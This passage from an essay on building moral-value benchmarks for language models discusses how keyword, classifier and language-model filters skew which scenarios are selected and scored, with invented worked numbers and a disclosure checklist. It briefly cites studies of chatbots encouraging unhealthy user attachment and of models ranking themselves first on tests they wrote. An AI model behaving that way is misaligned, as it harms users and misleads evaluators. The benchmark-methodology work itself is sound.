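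This weakens the finding that loyalty rises with closeness, because a prompt about a relative makes words such as "family" more likely in the answer. It affects the comparison between the three questions less, since the crimes and culprits are the same in each. The researchers also repeated the analysis with Mformer, the trained classifier, and found consistent patterns. In a small check with four human annotators, the models' loyalty scores had a correlation of about 0.7 with the annotators' choices. For care the correlation was about −0.54, so the annotators tended to see less concern for care in cases with more care words.

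### One list for selecting and scoring

The relational dilemmas came from a template, so no word list selected them. The problem gets worse when a builder uses the same list to choose the scenarios and to score the answers. Every scenario filed under loyalty then contains a loyalty word, so a program that copied each one back as its answer would get a loyalty hit and match the benchmark's label every time, without any understanding of the scenario.

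Real models don't copy whole scenarios, but many restate the case before they answer. Let $q$ be the chance that an answer repeats the word that got the scenario selected, and $a$ the chance that it contains another word from the same category. If these are independent, the share of answers with a hit is

$$1 - (1 - q)(1 - a)$$

Suppose two hypothetical models introduce loyalty words of their own equally often, with $a = 0.2$. One usually restates the case, with $q = 0.9$, and gets a hit in 92% of its answers. The other rarely does, with $q = 0.1$, and gets a hit in 28%. The first model appears to place far more weight on loyalty, but the whole difference comes from how often it restates the case. On scenarios without loyalty words to repeat, both would score 20%.

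A benchmark builder can report the copying program's score as a baseline, or ignore any word in the answer that also appears in the prompt. The second remedy is rough because it can miss judgments that reuse the prompt's words, such as "yes, she betrayed him." Human readers who don't know the scenario's category are a better check.

Similar overlap can arise when researchers look inside a model. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched for features, or patterns in the numbers a model computes as it reads, that correspond to the moral foundations. They found candidates by comparing the model's internal state on about 200 short scenarios per foundation with its state on breaches of mere convention. They checked a candidate's meaning partly by testing whether it lay close to the model's representations of the MFD 2.0 words for that foundation.

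Passing such a check ties a feature to the vocabulary of care, for instance, but a feature that responded only to words like "suffer" would also pass. Yu and colleagues have stronger evidence from steering. They pushed a model's internal state along a foundation's direction and recorded its answers to a moral questionnaire. The answers moved roughly in proportion to the push in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, which shows that the directions influence what models say about values. Measuring the directions on moral texts that contain no MFD 2.0 words would test whether they also respond to moral issues that a text doesn't name.

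### A paired rewriting test

A builder can measure how much moral words help a model by writing each scenario twice, with and without them, and keeping the facts the same. The two original stories about Tom and Dana would make a poor pair, because only the first says that Dana knew she was doing wrong and only the second says that Tom asked her to keep quiet. This pair is better:

> Tom told Dana over dinner that he was looking for another job and asked her to keep it to herself. By Monday she had betrayed his confidence by telling everyone on his floor.

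> Tom told Dana over dinner that he was looking for another job and asked her to keep it to herself. By Monday she had told everyone on his floor.

The test has five steps:

1. Draw scenarios at random from the benchmark and list the facts in each: who did what, who knew what, and what happened as a result.
2. Write one version with a word from the lexicon and one without, and run the filter on both to make sure that it keeps the first and drops the second.
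3. Write a second version without moral words, changing about as much of the text as in step 2. This shows how far ordinary rewording changes the answers.
4. Ask people who don't know the purpose of the test whether all the versions describe the same events, and drop the sets that don't.
5. Give the model each version in a separate conversation, once with an open task such as the lunch invitation and once with a direct question about right and wrong. Readers who can't see which version the model received then record whether each answer raises the issue.

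Suppose a builder tests a model on 200 pairs with the open task and gets these invented results:

| | Raises the issue without the moral word | Doesn't raise it without the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the issue with the moral word | 130 | 40 | 170 |
| Doesn't raise it with the word | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The model raises the issue in 85% of the scenarios with a moral word and 70% of those without, a difference of 15 points. Only the 50 pairs with different answers contribute to it. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which the model raised the issue only with the word, $c$ the number in which it did so only without, and $n$ the number of pairs, then

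$$\text{difference} = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}}$$

Here the standard error is about 3.4 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 22 points. Two unrelated sets of 200 scenarios with the same scores would give a wider interval, from about 7 to 23, and the builder couldn't rule out that one set was harder.

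Suppose the two versions without moral words give different answers in 20 pairs, 11 in one direction and 9 in the other. Ordinary rewording then changes one answer in ten but moves the total by only 1 point. The moral words have a much larger effect, mostly in one direction. If the direct question gives 95% with the word and 94% without it, the model judges these cases about equally well either way and needs the word only to detect them.

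Models can answer the same question differently when asked again, so one answer per version may be too few. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared 22 models on varied versions of moral scenarios. It used three forms of the question, two orders of the answer options and ten repetitions of each combination, for 60 answers per scenario. Averaging this many answers makes the result for each pair more reliable. But a wide range of scenarios is still necessary, because 60 answers about Tom and Dana cover only one kind of wrongdoing.

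The hardest part is keeping the meaning the same, since many moral words imply facts as well as a judgment. If a builder changes "stole the bike" to "took the bike", the owner may have given permission, so the plain version has to say that nobody asked. "Betrayed his confidence" also suggests that Dana had no excuse, while the plain version leaves open the possibility that Tom changed his mind on Sunday. A model that rates her more harshly in the "betrayed" version may be responding correctly to that difference in meaning. The builder can have separate groups of people rate each version and compare the difference in their ratings with the model's. If people's ratings also differ by 15 points, the versions probably differ in meaning, and the model's shift is not a sign of weak sensitivity.

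A builder can also put a listed word where it has no moral meaning, for example by having Tom and Dana eat at a restaurant where she has a loyalty card. A filter that looks for "loyalty" would keep that version. If adding the card made a model more likely to mention the broken confidence, the model would be reacting to the word itself, since the card has nothing to do with what Dana did.

The 15-point difference is between different wordings of the same events, but a filter also changes which events enter the benchmark. The builder therefore can't correct a score by treating the 15 points as the gap between matched and unmatched cases. To measure that gap, the builder needs real unmatched cases from the rejected texts.

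## Choosing a filter and documenting it

A benchmark builder can select texts by matching words, scoring similarity to seed words, running a trained classifier, prompting a language model, picking by hand, or drawing at random. Every method except the random draw applies some idea of relevance before the annotators start work.

| Method | Cost | What outsiders can inspect | Likely misses | How to check it |
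|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact word match | Almost nothing | The whole rule | Plainly worded cases, above all short ones | Label a random sample of the rejected texts |
| Similarity to seed words | Very little | Seed words, vectors and cut-off | One bad act in a long, mundane text | The same, with samples from several score ranges |
| Trained classifier | Little to run, a lot to train | The training texts, if published | Cases unlike the training texts | Test it on a random sample of the new source |
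| Language model | A few dollars, or thousands for a huge source | The prompt and the model's name | Cases the model itself overlooks | Label rejected texts, and repeat with another developer's model |
| Hand selection | Expert time | The chosen texts, rarely those passed over | Whatever the selectors don't look for | Have a second team select independently |
| Random sampling | A lot of reading if relevant texts are rare | Everything | Nothing systematic, though rare kinds seldom turn up | Check only the annotators |

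### The case for a plain list

Nguyen and colleagues criticize lexicons, but they acknowledge that word counts are easy to run, need no training and show directly which words produced a result. If half of a benchmark's loyalty items turn out to be about football, a reader can find "team" in the word list and see why, which isn't possible with a classifier.

Low cost is a weaker argument for word lists than it used to be. If a source has 100,000 posts of 150 tokens each, and the instructions add another 150 tokens per post, a language model has to read 30 million tokens. At the May 2025 prices listed in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025), that would cost $4.50 with GPT-4o-mini and $90 with Claude Sonnet 4. For a source of this size, the annotators cost far more than either filter.

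Repeatability is a better argument for using a word list. A published list with published matching rules returns the same texts today and in ten years. A company can withdraw a model used as a filter, and the model may sort a borderline post differently on a second run.

A word list also doesn't depend on any of the models under test. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) separates fixed rules from filters that use model outputs, and warns that the second kind can penalise a model for helping to build the test or for being related to one that did. Its example is MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test whose builders used a panel of models to remove questions from an older test. The ranking of models on the remaining old questions changed more than random removal would explain. The changes mainly affected models that scored close to guessing and the Llama 2 family, which held half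 of the panel's votes. The evidence didn't establish any reversal between panel members and unrelated models, so the damage in this case seems limited.

### Similarity scores as a first pass

Stecker and Hopp suggest that a method with a high moral signal, such as DDR, may suit the job of preselecting texts for human annotators. DDR gave the party manifestos higher scores than the other instruments did, so they expect it to miss fewer relevant texts. (They once describe this as putting precision over recall, but their argument plainly favours recall.)

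DDR's ability to score every text is a better reason to choose it than its high scores. A builder can lower the cut-off until the annotators have as many texts as they can read, whereas a word list leaves every text without a match tied at zero. High scores alone are a poor reason because adding 0.4 to every score would raise the signal without changing which texts rank highest.

A small change in the cut-off can greatly change how many texts are kept, because the manifesto scores averaged 0.43 with a standard deviation of only 0.03. If such scores follow a normal curve, a cut-off of 0.45 keeps 25% of texts and one of 0.47 keeps 9%. Fixing the percentage of texts to keep is therefore safer than fixing the score. DDR barely beat chance at ranking labelled texts in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, so this advice holds only for a loose first pass, with some texts also drawn from below the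 cut-off.

### Classifiers trained on filtered texts

Trained classifiers do better than lexicons on texts like the ones they were trained on. *MoralBERT* (2024) reports that its classifiers' average F1 was between 11% and 32% higher than that of word lists, word vectors and GPT-4 prompted without examples.

But Mformer's training texts came from collections selected partly with DDR or the original MFD. A classifier trained on such texts may have had few plainly worded examples to learn from, so it may miss similar cases when a builder uses it as a filter. Mformer probably misses fewer of them than the word list does, because half of the Reddit comments came from below the DDR cut-off and the underlying language model had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary text.

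A good score on held-out texts from the same collections can't rule out the gap, since those texts passed through the same selection. In a harder test, reported in *The Moral Gap*, Skórski and Landowska trained a classifier on one collection and tested it on another. Its AUC on tweets fell from 0.94 to 0.86 for moral content of any kind, and from 0.87 to 0.71 for loyalty. Both collections were DDR-enriched, so the drop on unfiltered text could be larger. *HateDay* (2024) found that tests on the usual academic datasets greatly overestimate how well hate speech detectors do on randomly drawn posts.

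*NaijaHate* shows one way to make a dataset less dependent on its original keywords. The project first labelled tweets found partly with 89 hate-related keywords. People then labelled a second sample, made up of the tweets a classifier rated most likely to be hateful. The hateful tweets in this sample had a more varied vocabulary than those in the first, and a larger share contained none of the original keywords. A benchmark builder could do the same starting from a value lexicon, though choosing only the classifier's highest-rated texts would still leave out cases that are hard to classify.

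### Language models as filters

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values that Anthropic's Claude models express in real conversations. They randomly sampled 700,000 conversations and had a language model judge whether each of Claude's responses rested mainly on facts or needed a good deal of interpretation. They kept the second kind, 308,210 conversations (44.0%). Human reviewers checked a sample of these decisions and found 94% accurate.

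If that sample was representative, the filter's recall must have been fairly good. Suppose 6% of all the decisions were wrong. Recall would be 88% if every error was a wrongly rejected conversation, since the filter would have kept 44 of every 50 relevant ones, and 100% if every error was a wrongly kept one. High accuracy implies good recall here because nearly half of the conversations were relevant. In a source where 2% of posts are relevant, a filter that rejects everything is 98% accurate but has a recall of zero.

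The study's results support searching for values without a word list. Helpfulness and professionalism were the most common values, each found in about 23% of the conversations, and a moral lexicon would be unlikely to include either. For users' values, however, Huang and colleagues counted only explicit statements, to protect privacy, and they found none in 54.9% of conversations. For Claude, they counted both stated and implied values, and found none in only 1.4%. Users and assistants write differently, but some of the difference must come from the stricter rule for users.

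When a language model does the filtering, the wording of its prompt is part of the criterion too. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that ask about one moral foundation at a time with a prompt that asks about all five together. On Reddit comments, the combined prompt raised the F1 for authority from 0.21 to 0.43 and for sanctity from 0.14 to 0.38. It also carried over to new kinds of text better than classifiers trained for the purpose. Adding words from a lexicon to the prompt brought no significant improvement. A paper that reports only "we filtered with GPT-4o-mini" therefore omits a choice that can more than double the filter's F1.

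Even a given model's recall depends on how researchers define the right answer. *The Moral Gap* counts a comment as expressing loyalty if any annotator thought so, and by that standard Claude Sonnet 4 missed 53.5% of the loyalty comments on Reddit. The same model missed only 8.7% by the estimated labels that Skorski and Landowska used in *Beyond Human Judgment*. Part of the difference may be artificial, because the later method treated the model as one more annotator, so its own answers helped set the labels. For moral content of any kind, the 2025 models in *The Moral Gap* missed between 15% and 41%, though current models may well miss less.

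When the source is very large, builders have to start filtering with a weak model. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, using real conversations with ChatGPT. The collection has 3.2 million opening messages, 1.4 million of them in English, and running a top model over all of them would have cost too much. The researchers filtered first with a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then with GPT-4o-mini, and finally with Claude Opus 4.6. This produced 1,047 candidates, of which 322 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable messages. They added 647 rewritten messages based on near misses.

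Messages that Qwen rejected never reached the better judges. If each of three judges passes 90% of the relevant messages it receives, only 73% pass all three. Checking for these losses by random sampling would take a lot of reading. If the filters missed as many relevant English messages as they kept, someone would have to read about 33,000 rejected messages to find 25 misses.

The filters selected messages that drew bad replies from ChatGPT, so a message that only other models answer badly was unlikely to be included. Huang and colleagues recognized this risk and had models from three companies answer the selected messages, then tested for every fault that any of the three showed. This adds checks to messages already in the set but doesn't recover those the filters left out. The rewrites help somewhat, since some began as messages that ChatGPT had handled well.

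### When the filter and the tested model share a blind spot

Suppose a source has 1,000 relevant cases and the tested model overlooks the moral issue in 200 of them, so its true score is 80%. The model used as a filter also overlooks the issue in 200 cases, and those cases are dropped. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the filter drops about 40 of the tested model's 200 failures, and the score on the remaining 800 cases stays at about 80%. If the models share 120 failures, only 80 of the tested model's failures remain and its score rises to 90%, an increase that a model failing on different cases would not receive.

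*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, and do so more often when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that shared errors make a consensus among models seem better supported than it is, so adding more judges helps less than it appears to. Neither paper tested moral filters, so the size of the effect on a value benchmark is unknown.

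Builders should at least avoid using one model for every step. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) had models write translation tests and score the results, and each model ranked itself first on its own test. The bias was larger than when a model only wrote the test. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Claude Opus 4.6 made the final selection and scored the answers. The ranking hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did the scoring instead, which is reassuring about the scoring but doesn't test whether the selection was biased.

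### The 7.2% of Reddit dilemmas

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare models' moral judgments with people's using posts from r/AmITheAsshole, but worried that the models had memorised them. They had GPT-4o-mini retell 22,451 posts without the forum's style and jargon. They then asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether each retelling seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) that it never flagged.

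The aim was sensible, but the rule may favour unusual dilemmas. Quarrels over wedding invitations are so common on forums that rewording one hardly hides its source. Chance may also have played a large part in which posts passed. If the model had flagged posts at random, with a 58% probability each time, about 7% would still have passed all three rounds.

The study's main finding is that models matched people's judgments well when people agreed with each other and badly when they didn't. Since people and models judged the same dilemmas, the filter probably didn't create this pattern, though it could have strengthened or weakened it. Russo and colleagues had topics and readers' verdicts for all 22,451 posts, so they could compare the kept and dropped posts on both without any new annotation.

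### Choosing by hand

Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) avoided automatic filters when they built *CIVICS*, a set of 699 statements in five languages for testing how models respond to value-laden topics. The researchers searched in languages they knew well, and five of them labelled the statements.

Their criteria are clearly described but narrow. The researchers chose statements from governments, institutions, campaign groups and news agencies that took a clear stance on one of five topics: immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy. These criteria suit a study of public controversies, but they exclude stories like Tom and Dana's. Coverage is also uneven. There are 219 statements on social welfare and 33 on surrogacy, and none of the surrogacy statements come from German, French or Turkish sources.

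People can also rely on keywords, as word lists do. At first, some of the annotators applied a label only if the statement contained a matching keyword, while others applied every label that seemed relevant. The team noticed this when they compared notes, and agreed to include all the relevant labels. It is usually impossible to audit hand selection for recall, because nobody records the texts that the selectors read and rejected.

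### A mixed design for 3,000 posts

Every filter misses some relevant cases, so a benchmark builder should use one to find cases cheaply and spend part of the budget checking what it rejected. The Reddit corpus and the study of gender talk on YouTube are partial precedents for this approach.

Suppose a source has 100,000 posts and the budget covers 3,000, each read by three annotators. A word list keeps 4,000 posts. A language model then reads the other 96,000 and marks 6,000 as possibly relevant. The builder draws a random sample from each of the three groups and tests a model on the relevant posts. The results here are invented:

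| Group | Posts in source | Posts read | Source posts per post read | Relevant posts found | Estimated relevant in source | Tested model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the word list | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 600 | 2,400 | 90% |
| Rejected, marked by the language model | 6,000 | 500 | 12 | 180 | 2,160 | 75% |
| Rejected, unmarked | 90,000 | 1,500 | 60 | 4 | 240 | 50% |

The word list's recall is 2,400 out of 4,800, or 50%, with an interval from roughly 46% to 54%.

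If $y_i$ is 1 when the tested model answers case $i$ correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the number of source posts the case represents, the score for the whole source is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \frac{540 \times 4 + 135 \times 12 + 2 \times 60}{600 \times 4 + 180 \times 12 + 4 \times 60} = \frac{3{,}900}{4{,}800} \approx 81\%$$

The paper should report 90% for matched cases (with a margin of about 2 points) and 72.5% for unmatched cases (about 8 points). The combined score of 81% has a margin of about 4 points. Each of the four cases in the last group represents 60 posts, so changing one answer there would move the unmatched score by 2.5 points.

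Other ways of choosing 3,000 posts to read give worse estimates. Reading only posts that the list kept would yield 1,800 matched cases and a score of 90% with a margin of 1.4 points, but that score would be 9 points too high. Reading posts drawn at random from the whole source would give an unbiased score, but its margin would be more than 6 points because only about 144 of the posts would be relevant.

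*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) gives the statistical basis for letting a language model sort the rejected posts in this way. Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the language model's label for post $i$ and $y_i$ now the annotators' label, each 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. Let $R_i$ be 1 if the annotators read the post and 0 if they didn't, and $\pi_i$ the chance that they would. The corrected label is

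$$\tilde{y}_i = \hat{y}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat{y}_i)$$

The language model marked 6,000 of the rejected posts. The annotators read 500 of these and found 320 false alarms, which removes 320 × 12 = 3,840. The four misses add 4 × 60 = 240. The corrected total is 2,400, which matches the table. The correction is valid even if the language model is bad, as long as the builder knows each post's chance of being sampled, but a bad model makes the result less precise.

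A builder without a language model can treat the rejected posts as one group. In this example, reading 2,000 posts would then turn up about 50 unmatched cases, compared with 184 using a model. If relevant posts are common, the filter isn't worth using. At a base rate of 30%, a random sample of 3,000 posts contains about 900 relevant ones and needs no weights.

### The checklist from 445 benchmarks

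Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmark papers gives an idea of how often builders document such choices. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Builders reused data from earlier benchmarks in 42.6% of the papers and relied entirely on easily available datasets in 12.3%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most of the rankings didn't show whether the differences could be due to chance.

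The review ends with eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. The table applies seven of them to word-filtered benchmarks. It leaves out the other, preparing for the chance that models have seen the test items in training, because it is no more relevant to word-filtered benchmarks than to others.

| Recommendation | For a word-filtered value benchmark |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Say whether the test covers moral situations or moral language, and which concerns it leaves out |
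| Measure only the phenomenon | Run the paired rewriting test, to see whether moral words are helping the model |
| Build a representative dataset | Estimate recall, and add cases from the rejected texts |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Trace borrowed items back to the search that first found them |
| Use statistical methods | Give intervals for recall and for matched and unmatched scores |
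| Analyse the errors | Sort wrong answers by whether the scenario contains a listed word |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why the listed words should lead to the situations the test is about |

Bean and colleagues suggest printing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each item skipped. They don't expect any benchmark to meet every item.

For their own screening, they used GPT-4o mini, which reached an F1 of 84% on a hand-labelled sample of 50 papers. They acknowledge that it may have wrongly excluded some papers. Recall would have been more informative about that risk than F1, because an F1 of 84% is compatible with any recall from 72% to 100%.

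### What to disclose

The first three items below take almost no effort to report, but they support claims only about texts that the filter keeps. A paper that makes claims about moral situations in the source as a whole needs to report the next three.

| Disclose | What a reader can conclude from it |
|---|---|
| The source, its size and dates, and every step that removed texts | Which situations could have entered the benchmark |
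| The word list and matching rules, or the model, prompt and cut-off | Whether someone else could repeat the selection |
| The share of kept texts that annotators judged relevant | The filter's precision, but not its recall |
| The labels from a random sample of rejected texts | The filter's recall, with an interval |
| The kinds of case among the misses and among the kept texts | Whether the filter changed the mix of cases as well as the number |
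| Separate scores for matched and unmatched cases, with sampling weights | Whether a score or ranking holds for the whole source |
| Results of the paired rewriting test | Whether moral wording changes a model's answers to the same events |
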